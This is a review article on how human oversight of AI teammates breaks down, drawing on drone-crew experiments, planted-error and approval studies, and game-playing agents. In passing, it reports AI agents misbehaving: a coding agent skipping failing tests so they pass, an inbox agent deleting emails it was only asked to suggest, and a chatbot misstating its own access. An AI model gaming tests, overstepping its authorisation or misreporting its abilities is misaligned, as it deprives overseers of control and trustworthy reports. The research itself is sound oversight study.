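# What experiments with AI teammates show about human oversight breaking down

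## What the experiments studied and how they measure oversight

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to notice, check and correct an automated system's mistakes. Laws and company policies rely heavily on it. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires people to keep meaningful control over high-risk systems. For decades, psychologists and engineers have tested whether people can do this work, first with pilots and plant operators who supervised machines, and later with teams in which software did one of the jobs.

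An AI teammate, called a synthetic teammate in older papers, is a software agent that fills a role in a team and whose work the other members depend on. A human-autonomy team has at least one person and one autonomous agent that depend on each other to finish a task. The newest AI teammates are LLM agents. A large language model (LLM) is the kind of AI model that powers chatbots, and an LLM agent is a system built on one that uses tools such as a code editor or a database to plan and carry out many steps with little direction at each step.

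The research grew out of work on automation that wasn't treated as a teammate. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the basic problem for operators of industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. In the 2010s researchers made software a member of the crew, as in the experiments where a synthetic pilot flew a simulated drone alongside two people. LLM agents followed from about 2024, and researchers no longer needed a person to impersonate the AI. One project at Northwestern University, for example, replaces that person with an LLM-powered teammate. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 studies from 2015 to 2025 and saw a shift since 2020 from controlled demonstrations towards applied work.

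Bainbridge's paper reports no experiment, but its argument still shapes the field. Designers automate a process because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Control skills fade without practice, so an expert who has only been monitoring may have become a novice again, and has to take over just when the process is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual. The operator also lacks knowledge of the current situation. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but someone who must step in suddenly has no time to do this.

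Watching is no easier than taking over. Vigilance experiments had already found that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. One remedy was to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge noted that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". She also warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until it is beyond control, and she wanted machines that fail obviously. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same irony now applies to LLM agents. It is a position paper, and much of the evidence it gathers on fading skills is early.

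### Operating a tool, supervising a teammate

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, explain the difference with two aircraft. A pilot sets an autopilot's heading and altitude much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift, because the function is rigid and easy to verify. The same pilot would probably be reluctant to fly a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman, because the drone chooses its own actions and the pilot has to rely on it to choose well. They conclude that in a human-autonomy team, the machine needs the authority to act and must be able to communicate, including making its intentions clear. The people and the machine must also share an understanding of the task and of who does what, and depend on each other's work.

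*Working with Agentic ‘Teammates’* (2026) describes the definition of "teammate" as contentious and cites Hughes and Habli, who ask whether the term causes confusion by borrowing a framework built for groups of humans. That concern is fair, but the label matters less for oversight than the fact that other people depend on the agent's work and build on it.

Suppose a developer, a tester and a release manager are preparing a new version of an accounting program. With an ordinary tool, such as a script, the developer starts it herself, it does one thing, and she looks at the result. But this team also has an LLM agent with its own account in the team's chat and code, and the developer asks it to move the customer records into a new format. The agent plans the job, writes the conversion script, runs the tests, fixes two failures and posts a message that the records are ready. Because of that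 message, the tester moves on to something else and the release manager drafts the announcement, although nobody has seen most of the agent's steps.

As a user, the developer wants the agent to get the release out, but as its overseer, she is now also supposed to doubt it. Mitchell and colleagues point to this double role, and add that agents produce intermediate actions faster than people can meaningfully review them. The tester and the release manager are in an even stranger position because they rely on work they never asked for.

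For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft, and found at least four forms of oversight. In the release team, the developer would limit what the agent may touch before it starts, work out a plan with it, watch it run, and review the finished script. The developers in the study settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for example by treating passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. Researchers can learn about such habits from interviews, but not how many errors got through.

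### The oversight chain

Now suppose the agent's script drops every customer who has no email address. The tests pass because every customer in the test data has one. An error like this, which triggers no warning and passes the checks provided, is a silent defect. The team has to complete five steps to stop it.

1. Notice that something may be wrong. The agent's message gives no hint of trouble, so somebody has to wonder what the tests leave out.
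2. Make a check that could reveal the error. Running the same tests again cannot do it. Counting the customers before and after the conversion can.
3. Read the result correctly. If the count has fallen by 200, the tester has to recognise lost customers and not assume that the agent removed duplicates.
4. Correct the error, both in the script and in the records it has already converted.
5. Tell the others, since the release manager still believes the records are ready.

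The core of this chain follows *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which traced whether programmers reviewing a coding agent's work made a check relevant to the task, whether that check produced evidence that exposed the defect, whether they recognised the defect, and whether they fixed it. Those programmers worked alone, but in a team, people who find a defect also have to tell their teammates about it.

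A single break in the chain is enough for the error to survive, and the experiments in each later section show such a break. People have little to notice when a teammate volunteers no information or behaves in ways they did not anticipate. They may stop checking altogether after long experience with a system that is usually right, or after a long run of approval requests. Others check diligently, but in a way that could not have exposed the error. When several people share the work, each may assume that someone else has checked or has already told the rest.

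### Naming the errors and measuring the oversight

Research on automated aids divides people's mistakes into two types, following a definition by Mosier and colleagues quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software. An omission error means missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. A commission error means following a wrong automated instruction despite available information that contradicts it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes medical examples of each, in which a doctor overlooks a harmful prescription because no alert appeared, or withholds a medicine because of an inappropriate alert. In the release team, missing the lost customers is an omission error. If the agent recommended deleting the old records and the release manager did so while her screen showed a falling customer count, that would be a commission error.

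Some studies link commission errors to people consulting less of the information that could contradict the system. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that other studies have found people who make these errors even after consulting that information. This is why reading a result correctly is a separate step from looking at it.

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output or action when it is wrong. By this definition, a person who accepts a correct answer without checking it has not over-relied, even if that looks careless. Researchers can therefore measure over-reliance only if they know which outputs or actions were wrong.

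Dissanayake and colleagues separate three things that "oversight" can mean:

- Perceived oversight is people's own assessment of how carefully and successfully they evaluated the agent's work. The researchers asked for ratings of confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5.
- Behavioural oversight is what an observer can see people do to look for evidence, such as reading the code, going back to the requirements or running extra tests.
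- Effective oversight means that a person finds and corrects the error that is there. The researchers scored it as yes or no for each defect.

A tester who reruns the same useless tests four times and feels thorough would score well on perceived and behavioural oversight but still miss the agent's error. Effective oversight is the measure that matters for safety, but someone who distrusted everything and rewrote all of the agent's work by hand could score perfectly on it, which would defeat the purpose of using the agent. A detection rate is therefore more informative when researchers also report how long people took and how often they rejected correct work.

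Much of the literature measures something other than oversight. In the studies that Kargarnovin and colleagues reviewed, performance was the most common subject, followed by trust. A team can perform well without checking anything if its agent happens to be right, and trust is an attitude that may or may not change what people check. These studies therefore provide only indirect evidence about oversight and need careful interpretation.

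Pushing information means sending a teammate what they need before they ask, and pulling means asking for it. If the agent had posted "I skipped 200 records without an email address", it would have pushed the one fact that mattered. Social loafing is putting less effort into a task because others share it, as when the tester skims the script because the developer will also read it. Diffusion of responsibility occurs when each member of a group feels less bound to act because others could act. This would have happened if all three colleagues had seen the odd customer count and each had left it for another to raise.

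### Four kinds of evidence

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person plays the AI. The method dates from the early 1980s, when computers handled ordinary language badly. Schecter, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Vero*, explain that researchers still use it when a technology doesn't exist yet, when it isn't available to them, or when they want to learn its effects before paying to build it. Their version needs little more than a video call, some animations and a trained person to speak for the agent. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming*, used the method to simulate an autonomous member of a drone crew, and found that low-performing teams trusted the agent less than the other teams did.

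The main strength of the Wizard-of-Oz method is that researchers can give every team the same failure at the same minute, while participants believe their partner is a machine. But the researchers invent the failures and a human acts them out, so they can learn a good deal from these studies about how people respond to an agent's mistakes, but almost nothing about which mistakes a real agent makes.

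Some studies use a working agent, so the awkward timing and misunderstandings are the agent's own. The synthetic pilot was real software, and *Out of sync* (2026) followed people for five weeks with a teammate built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Researchers can't control when a working agent makes errors, so two teams may face quite different ones. The findings also depend partly on one model, which newer models soon overtake. The form of the agent matters as well. *Working with Agentic ‘Teammates’* notes that earlier studies overwhelmingly used chatbots serving a single user, Wizard-of-Oz set-ups or video game bots. Its agent took part in group and individual conversations and had its own account and identity in the workspace, which is much closer to what companies now sell.

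In a planted-error study, researchers put a known mistake into the agent's work and record who catches it. This is the most direct way to measure effective oversight, because the researchers know the right answer. Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects in short programs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger experiment with approvals. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user's permission before it runs a command. Partway through a session with each of 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

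The catch rates from these studies are somewhat unreliable as absolute numbers, partly because they depend on which errors the researchers chose. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* resolved one silent defect in 8% of attempts and another in 75%. The stakes are also artificial. Anthropic's testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and they knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what. Comparisons within one study, such as between early and late in a session, are more reliable.

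Usage records from products, by contrast, cover a large amount of real work but usually do not show whether users' decisions were correct. One Anthropic analysis drew on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many people approve by reflex. That may well be true, but the company also says that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which a perfectly attentive user would approve too. Anthropic needed the planted command because the approval rate alone cannot distinguish reflexive users from attentive ones. The company published both the approval rate and the planted-command result while announcing a feature that replaces these requests with an automated check, so it had a commercial reason to find manual approval inadequate.

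## How a teammate that does not volunteer information changes a team

In the release team, the agent announced that the customer records were ready and did not mention the ones it had dropped. Experiments on a simulated drone suggest that people working with such an agent tend to go quiet as well, rather than making up for its silence by asking more questions and keeping each other better informed.

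*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the two experiments most relevant here. Both used a laboratory task that researchers had run in various versions since the late 1990s. Three team members fly one drone, and each has only part of the information the team needs. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each point on it. The pilot controls heading, altitude and airspeed. The photographer operates the camera and knows what height and speed a good picture requires. In both experiments, the team members could communicate only by text chat.

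Each team flies five missions in a day. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually has 11 or 12 targets to photograph. The team starts every mission with 1,000 points and loses points for missed targets, a low rate of good photographs, and time during which a warning or alarm is showing.

### One target, from plan to photograph

Suppose the next target is called H-area. The navigator writes to the pilot that H-area is a target with a required airspeed between 50 and 200, no altitude limit, and an effective radius of 5, meaning the camera works within five nautical miles. The researchers call this step information. The photographer needs the drone above 3,000 feet and settles this with the pilot, which is the negotiation step. Once the drone is inside the radius, she takes the picture, compares it with an example of a good one, and tells both colleagues that she has it. This message is called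 feedback, and without it the pilot doesn't know whether to fly on or turn back.

Timing matters as much as order. The pilot needs the figures well before the drone arrives, because the photographer can't get a good picture while the drone is still changing speed or height (Bibyk, Blaha and Myers, 2021, *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium*).

A photographer who writes "above 3,000 for H-area" while the drone is still on its way has pushed the information. If the pilot has to ask for the altitude, the pilot has pulled it, which takes an extra message and an extra wait. In an earlier comparison of chat with voice, Cooke and colleagues found that recipients opened a chat message an average of 10.5 seconds after it was sent. A question and its answer therefore take about 20 seconds before anyone touches the controls.

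A second weakness of pulling is that people must first realise something is missing. In the first of the two experiments, the researchers cut the chat link between two members during some missions and planned to score how well the team coped. They had to drop the measure because the breaks went largely unnoticed. A colleague who has lost the connection looks the same as one with nothing to report. The release manager has the same difficulty with an agent that posts nothing about skipped records.

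### When people only believed that the pilot was software

Twenty teams of three completed the first experiment. The researchers told the navigator and photographer in ten teams that their pilot was a synthetic agent, and told those in the other ten that the pilot was a person at another location. In fact, every pilot was an ordinary participant in a separate room, so the pilots in both groups were on average equally able to fly and write English, and only their teammates' belief about them differed.

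*Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) reported, as a preliminary observation, that teammates ignored the supposed agent and sent it terse messages. The full data show a milder effect. Teams exchanged about as many messages per mission when they believed the pilot was synthetic (roughly 109) as when they believed it was a remote person (102), although this count does not reflect the messages' length or friendliness. People who thought the pilot was software made more suggestions, 696 against 511, which Cooke and colleagues interpreted as a wish to control it. That difference appeared in some missions but not others and passed only a lenient statistical test. The same people also agreed more strongly that the pilot was a good team member, were keener to work with it again, and reported a lower workload by the last mission.

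Teams that believed their pilot was synthetic seem to have planned less, though they were not hostile to it. Planning here means sending messages that look beyond the current step, such as asking where the drone will go after the next waypoint. In *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2018) found that teams who believed their pilot was human planned more and performed better, and that the lack of planning in the other group was associated with poorer results. They concluded that merely believing the pilot to be synthetic made it harder for people to anticipate what their teammates would need.

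The two accounts of this experiment give conflicting results for performance, probably because there were two measures. In the technical report, the mission scores are nearly identical, at 259 for the "remote" teams and 256 for the "synthetic" ones. The "synthetic" teams did worse on target processing efficiency, for which a team starts with 1,000 points at each target and loses one for every second the drone spends inside the target's radius and 200 for a bad or missed photograph. A team can waste time at many targets and still get an average mission score, since that score also depends on warnings and alarms.

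A bigger problem is that many participants may not have fully believed the pilot was synthetic. When the researchers asked the navigators and photographers in the "synthetic" teams whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was human, 90% said yes. Cooke and colleagues think that the wording of the question prompted some of those answers and that nobody can now tell how many. If most participants did have doubts, a firm belief might have had a larger effect. Either way, the experiment is modest evidence that the label alone makes people plan less.

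### A software pilot, a novice and an expert

The second experiment used a real synthetic teammate, a pilot that the US Air Force Research Laboratory had built on ACT-R. ACT-R is a software framework that models human thinking with modules for memory, vision and movement, and a central set of if-then rules. The pilot had about 2,400 such rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. Ten teams flew with it. In another ten, the pilot was a novice recruited like the other participants. In the last ten, a trained experimenter flew the drone and followed a script for requesting and sharing information at the right moment. The navigators and photographers in all 30 teams were ordinary participants.

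In 120 test runs with simple software partners, the software pilot averaged 889 points on the pilot's individual score, which counts such things as alarms and straying off course. The novices in the experiment averaged about 765. When the software worked with two people, its average fell to 608. Some of the drop came from malfunctions. In four missions the software stopped interacting with teammates who were writing to it correctly, and the researchers had to estimate those scores statistically. But they had predicted from the start that it would do better on its own than as part of a team.

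These are the averages that Cooke and colleagues report:

| Measure | ACT-R pilot | Novice pilot | Trained experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's individual score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Quality of teamwork at each target, rated 1 to 5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Inquiries about others, first mission to fifth | 5.5 to 5.8 | 14.2 to 7.4 | 17.9 to 12.7 |
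| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The type of pilot had a large effect, accounting for about 45% of the variation between teams in mission score (η² = 0.45), 40% in target processing efficiency and 67% in the rated quality of teamwork. Most of this came from the teams with the experimenter as pilot, which did much better than the other two groups on all three measures. They were also the only teams whose mission scores improved with practice. Scores stayed level for teams with novice pilots and fell between the first and fifth missions for teams with the software pilot.

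McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, conclude that the teams with the software pilot performed as well at the mission level as the all-human novice teams. That is a generous reading of an inconclusive result. Each group had only ten teams, and scores within each group varied by about 94 points. By a rough calculation from those figures, the true difference could be anywhere from 40 points in the novices' favour to 130 in the software teams' favour. The software teams were clearly behind on target processing efficiency, by 46 points, which is equivalent to an extra 46 seconds at every target or one more spoiled photograph at about every fourth target.

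This experiment did not measure oversight directly, because nobody planted errors in the pilot's work. The closest measure is how often teams overcame what the researchers call roadblocks, unexpected events such as a new target appearing mid-mission. To overcome one, somebody has to notice the change and tell the right colleague in time. The odds of overcoming a roadblock were about four times as high for the experimenter's teams as for the novices' teams, and about seven times as high as for the teams with the software pilot. The difference between the software pilot's teams and the novices' teams could be due to chance. *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2019) examined how team members passed on news of a roadblock, and found that teams with the software pilot scored significantly lower than all-human teams. Passing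 on the news is the last step in the oversight chain, in which whoever has found the problem tells the others.

### Pushing, pulling and how silence spreads

Teams with the software pilot sent fewer status updates and repeated more of their requests. Cooke and colleagues summarize this as pulling information more than pushing it.

The study's own averages suggest a slightly different description, in which the software's teams made few status updates and few inquiries. Updates still outnumbered inquiries, by 14.9 to fewer than 6. In the first mission these teams made fewer than half as many inquiries as the novices' teams and fewer than a third as many as the experimenter's. In both groups with a human pilot, inquiries then fell over later missions, as one would expect if people were learning what their colleagues needed and sending it unasked. In the software's teams, the number of inquiries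 barely changed.

The experimenter's teams asked the most questions and were easily the best, so this research doesn't show that asking is a bad sign. Their pilot's script included questions timed to get the information for each target when the team needed it. A well-timed question also teaches a colleague what to send next time. Having to ask twice is a worse sign, because it means the first request failed.

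The researchers call this entrainment, meaning that one member's way of communicating gradually changes how the others communicate, both with that member and with each other. Linguists use the same word when people in conversation take up each other's vocabulary or sentence patterns. The ACT-R pilot could ask for the information it needed, but it was poor at identifying what the navigator and photographer needed, or when. The researchers interpret the two humans' behavior as adapting to the pilot's. The humans stopped anticipating each other's needs and volunteered less information, although they could still talk to each other as freely as before.

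The experimenter's teams are good evidence that one member can influence how the whole team works. Their navigators and photographers were no more experienced than those on other teams, and their only advantage was a colleague who asked for and gave information at the right time. The first experiment also supports this, since planning suffered there even though every pilot was human.

The idea that people copied the software's passivity is harder to establish. The published averages are for whole teams and include the pilot's own messages, so a quiet pilot lowers them even if nobody imitates it. Counting only the messages between the navigator and the photographer would be a much better test. The timing also fits the idea a little poorly, because entrainment should build up over the day, yet inquiries in the software's teams were already rare in the first mission. People may have adapted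 within minutes, or they may never have developed the habits that the other teams picked up, which would be a failure to learn rather than copying.

The practical result for oversight is much the same whichever it was. If the release team works like the drone crews, an uncommunicative agent leaves out facts and also makes the tester, who has seen an odd customer count, less likely to mention it to the release manager.

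### A number for how predictable a team is

Researchers have also tried to capture these habits in a single figure. They divide a mission into one-minute windows and record which of the three team members sent a message in each. Recurrence analysis then compares every pair of minutes and marks those in which exactly the same members wrote. On a grid with time along both axes, a sequence of minutes that repeats an earlier one appears as a diagonal line of marks, and any other match appears as an isolated point.

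Determinism, or DET, is the share of all the marks that lie on diagonal lines of at least some minimum length:

DET = (Σ l·P(l) over lines of at least the minimum length) ÷ (Σ l·P(l) over lines of every length)

Here l is the length of a line and P(l) is the number of lines of that length, counting a single point as a line of length one. Knight, Kennedy and McComb interpret determinism as predictability in *Using recurrence analysis to examine group dynamics*.

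For example, a six-minute mission might produce the record A B C A B B, where A is a minute in which only the navigator writes, B is one in which only the pilot does, and C is one in which only the photographer does. The minimum line length is two. Minute 1 matches minute 4, and minute 2 matches minute 5. Because the second match directly follows the first, the two form a line of length two. Minute 6 matches minutes 2 and 5, but neither match continues a repeated stretch, so these are lone points. P(2) is therefore 1 and P(1) is 2, which makes DET 2 ÷ (2 + 2), or 50%.

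A team with the record A B C A B C would score 100%, because all of its matches lie on one line of length three. A team with the record A B C B A C would score 0%, although each member wrote just as often. DET therefore depends on the order in which members write, not on what they say. Silence also counts as a state. If nobody writes for six minutes, every minute matches every other one, and DET is 14 ÷ 15, or 93%.

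*Team Coordination and Effectiveness in Human Autonomy Teaming* (2019) applied measures of this kind to the second experiment. Teams with the software pilot measured as rigid, and teams with a novice as unstable. The experimenter's teams fell in between, in a state the paper calls metastable. A metastable team has a routine but can leave it when something unexpected happens. These teams had the best mission scores and handled roadblocks best. The paper concludes that both too much and too little stability are associated with poor results.

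Each of the published determinism percentages describes a single team chosen as an example, so they are less decisive than they look. In the first experiment, the figure was 77.6% for a team that believed its pilot was synthetic and 46% for one that believed its pilot was human, but Cooke and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups when they compared all 20 teams. In the second experiment, it was 52% for a team with the software pilot, 34% for one with a novice pilot and 47% for one with the experimenter as pilot.

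In the example team with the software pilot, the high figure also came largely from minutes when all three members were silent, so the label "rigid" partly reflects silence rather than training in a fixed procedure. The second experiment also can't show that moderate stability causes good performance, because the teams with moderate stability also had an expert pilot, who would have helped them whatever rhythm their messages followed.

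### Whether better language would solve the problem

One objection to these findings is that the ACT-R pilot's English was severely limited, while LLM agents are very good at English. The researchers gave participants a page of instructions on how to write to the pilot, with model sentences. If a navigator mistyped H-area as "haere", the software would probably not recognise it. It also could not reliably connect facts that arrived in separate messages. If the navigator named the next waypoint and the photographer then sent an altitude for the current one, the pilot might assign that altitude to the wrong waypoint. An LLM agent would rarely make these mistakes.

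The instructions may also have hurt the teams. Bibyk and colleagues examined the chat logs from the second experiment and found that navigators in all three groups, including those with human pilots, wrote unusually uniform messages. Around 90% of their messages about a waypoint's limits covered speed, altitude and radius, even where no limit applied, and nearly all followed the order of the example in the instructions. In an earlier experiment, where teammates spoke to each other and had no such instructions, navigators gave all three only 40 to 50% of the time, and different teams settled on different orders. Ten earlier teams that used chat without the instructions improved over their first four missions, while the novice teams that had the instructions did not. Bibyk and colleagues suspect that an imposed format works less well than one a team develops itself. This remains a hypothesis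 because they compared separate experiments after the fact, but it suggests that some of the uniformity in the second experiment came from the instructions rather than the pilot.

Still, all three groups had that page, so it can't explain the differences between them. According to Demir and colleagues, the experimenter imitated a synthetic teammate from a script and also used a limited range of messages, but sent and requested information on time. The experimenter's teams did best on almost everything, so a few stock phrases at the right moments were evidently enough for good teamwork on this task.

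That answers half of the objection. The experimenter imitated a machine when writing messages but could understand whatever the others typed, and was also an expert at flying the drone. No pilot in the experiment combined perfect comprehension with a poor sense of what its colleagues needed to know, so the experiment can't separate the effects of that poor sense from those of poor comprehension. LLM agents come close to having this combination.

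### From too little information to too much

*Collaborative Gym* (2024) presents a framework in which people and LLM agents work on a task together, and a second version in which simulated users replace the people. Three of the paper's authors read 150 records of collaboration from each version and labelled what had gone wrong. The most common problems were in communication and situational awareness. The paper defines communication problems as failures to exchange information that disrupt understanding, coordination or the task itself. The ranking of error types by frequency was similar with real and simulated users (a rank correlation of 0.80). One recurring pattern in the records of successful work was an agent that communicated proactively, that is, pushed information.

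These agents could write good English and still made such errors, which counts against the idea that fluency alone would correct the drone pilot's failure to volunteer information. An agent that can explain any fact may still not recognise which one its colleague is missing. These agents are two years old, though, and an agent of late 2026 may well make such errors far less often.

There are signs that teams with AI agents now communicate more, at least in quantity, in contrast to the silent minutes on the drone. In an MIT study summarised by the United Nations University, teams of people and AI agents sent 137% more messages than all-human teams. The people in them sent 23% more messages about producing content, such as suggestions and instructions, and 23% fewer social messages. They also did 20% less direct editing of the text.

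However, counting messages doesn't measure pushing, because the count doesn't show whether anyone sent the fact that a colleague needed. In the first drone experiment, teams that sent more messages had, if anything, slightly lower mission scores (a correlation of −0.34, which could be chance with 20 teams). The release team's agent might post 40 updates about files it has opened and tests it has passed, and mention the dropped customers in the thirty-first or not at all. The release manager, who has stopped reading by the tenth, misses them either way. People can therefore receive too much information and still lack what they need. This failure may be harder to notice in an agent that writes a lot than in one that writes nothing, because the agent that writes a lot seems to be keeping everyone informed.

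How often this happens in real teams is an open question, and researchers have paid it little attention. Of the 104 studies in the review by Kargarnovin and colleagues, only eight have communication as their first or only subject, five of them from 2024 or 2025. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a scoping review, describes human-autonomy teams as poorly coordinated and rigid, but it relies largely on research on remotely piloted aircraft, so it adds little about LLM agents. The question was also unusually easy to study in the drone task, because the researchers knew in advance which three or four facts each member needed at each target and could check whether they had arrived. Nobody has such a list in a software project, where the most important fact is often one that no one expected to need.

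## Why people fail to anticipate what an AI teammate will do

Teammates need fewer messages when each can guess what the others are about to do. A navigator doesn't ask whether the pilot will slow down before a target, because any sensible pilot would. Guesses like this depend on a rough model of the other person's goals, abilities and current knowledge. People learn to build such models from experience with other people, and every part of the model can be wrong when the teammate is a machine.

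People most easily misjudge an agent's goals, because its output looks like the work of someone who shares the team's purpose. The developer in the release team assumes that her agent is trying to produce correct customer records, when it may only be trying to make the tests pass. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) quotes a user whose coding agent, when asked to make failing tests pass, marked them to be skipped.

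An agent's limits are hard to guess because its abilities don't go together the way a person's do. A colleague who can write a conversion script can surely also notice that 200 customers are missing, but an agent that can write the script may not. Asking the agent what it can do may not help either. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of reported incidents, describes how Snapchat's My AI told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's.

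People also misjudge what an agent knows. If the developer mentioned last week that some older customers have no email address, a tester who was in the room will probably remember. The agent may have started a new session since then and have no record of the conversation.

### Predicting an agent and detecting its failure

People who fail to predict what an agent will do may still notice once it has done it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which messages in her inbox she could archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions but also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. Emily doesn't expect this, but she notices at once, checks the mailbox and finds she has lost nothing important.

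People can also predict a mistake and still fail to notice it. A developer may know that agents sometimes drop awkward records but miss it this time because nothing on her screen shows it. Effective oversight requires detection, and prediction mainly helps by telling people where to look. Prediction matters more when an action is irreversible. If the agent had permanently deleted a contract, noticing quickly would not have helped Emily.

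### Broken displays, a confused pilot and a hijacking

The third experiment on the simulated drone tested how teams coped with several kinds of failure. McNeese and colleagues recruited 44 people to work in 22 pairs as navigator and photographer. A trained experimenter in another room played the pilot, using a restricted vocabulary, and the pairs believed this pilot was software. Each pair flew ten missions in two long sessions, one or two weeks apart. The first mission ran normally, and after that the researchers introduced failures at chosen targets.

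Some of these failures affected the display that the pilot and photographer shared. For example, it might show the wrong next waypoint or the wrong distance to the target, and the team still had to get a good photograph within 400 seconds. In other cases, the pilot itself misunderstood a message or didn't anticipate what the team was about to need. The two humans could overcome the pilot's failures by consistently sending it the correct information about the target.

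The last failure was a simulated cyber-attack in the final ten minutes of the tenth mission. The drone headed for enemy territory while the pilot denied that it was going there. To stop it, the navigator or photographer had to notice that the drone was off course and report it by chat to an intelligence contact, played by the experimenter. During training, the experimenters had pointed out the forbidden waypoint to the navigators and told them to raise the alarm if the drone approached it.

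Teams improved at most things with practice. Their scores rose, and they shared more information without being asked and requested less. As the missions went on, they overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the pilot's failures. They did badly against the attack.

One plausible explanation is that a faulty display poses much the same problem every time, whereas teams have to infer a misunderstanding from what the pilot does. A team that has settled into a smooth routine with the pilot may also have less reason to suspect one. But the explanation could be more mundane. The sessions lasted six or seven hours, so people were tired by the later missions. The pilot's failures were also of different kinds, and the later ones may simply have been harder. The attack came only once, so no team had a chance to get better at handling it.

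Growing distrust evidently didn't solve the problem. McNeese and colleagues found that trust in the pilot fell over time in high-, medium- and low-performing teams, while the teams were overcoming fewer of its failures. People who are generally suspicious of a teammate still don't know which of its actions to check. The evidence on when trust fell is thin, though, because participants rated it only after the fourth and tenth missions. The second rating came just after the hijacking, which may account for much of the fall.

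The researchers also compared two teams in the tenth mission. One overcame all three types of failure, and each of its members sent more messages during each failure than members of other teams. The other overcame only the display failure. Its navigator sent no messages while the pilot was malfunctioning, and during the attack its photographer either failed to anticipate what the others needed or didn't know anything was wrong.

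The successful team's communication was probably the more flexible of the two, although the published account calls it more rigid. Its determinism, which measures how predictably members take turns to write, was 48%, against 54% for the unsuccessful team, and a higher figure normally means more rigid communication. The account also concludes that teams did better when they were more flexible, which suggests the wording is a slip. Who wrote during the failures is more informative than either figure, although the successful team may have written more because it had already noticed the trouble.

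Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, a thesis on the same experiment, looked for signs that teams were trying new ways of working together by counting messages whose content, or whose combination of sender and recipient, was new to that team. High-performing teams sent more of these messages than middle-performing teams. Lematta had expected high-performing teams to send more than low-performing teams too, but reports a difference only from the middle group, perhaps because struggling teams also try new things. The result weakly supports the idea that people learn an agent's limits by experimenting with it.

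### Learning to play with a machine

Machine learning researchers met the same problem when they tried to build agents that could play cooperative games with people. Three of their experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the agents couldn't explain themselves or answer questions. But the experiments clearly show what happens when partners' expectations of each other don't match.

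The standard way to train a game-playing agent was self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself. This works well in competitive games, where an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains that in cooperative games, a human partner's mistake can hurt it. In the paper's competitive example, an agent that assumes the human will play perfectly expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake, while in the cooperative example it expects 8 and gets 1.

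Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and then plate and serve it. They trained one agent by self-play, a second with a changing population of other agents, and a third with a model of human play. They built that model from about 16 recorded games between people on each of five kitchen layouts. They then recruited 60 people online, and each played all five layouts with one type of agent.

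The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than the other two. It beat both on three layouts and roughly matched the better one on the remaining two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without the human model usually acted as if everyone would walk in one particular direction. People followed no such rule, so the agents kept colliding with them until the people gave way. On another layout, the self-play agent waited for soup from the top pot while its human partner was filling the bottom one.

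This failure began with the agent's wrong model of the person, but the person also had trouble making sense of the agent's habits. People could learn those habits. In the smallest kitchen, they worked out the exact route the agent always took when carrying soup and kept out of its way. Carroll and colleagues think this adaptation by people is why self-play agents were at less of a disadvantage with real people than with simulated ones. People could adapt because every mistake was a collision or a wait that they could see.

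Later training methods reduced the problem. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained to cope with many different conventions beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

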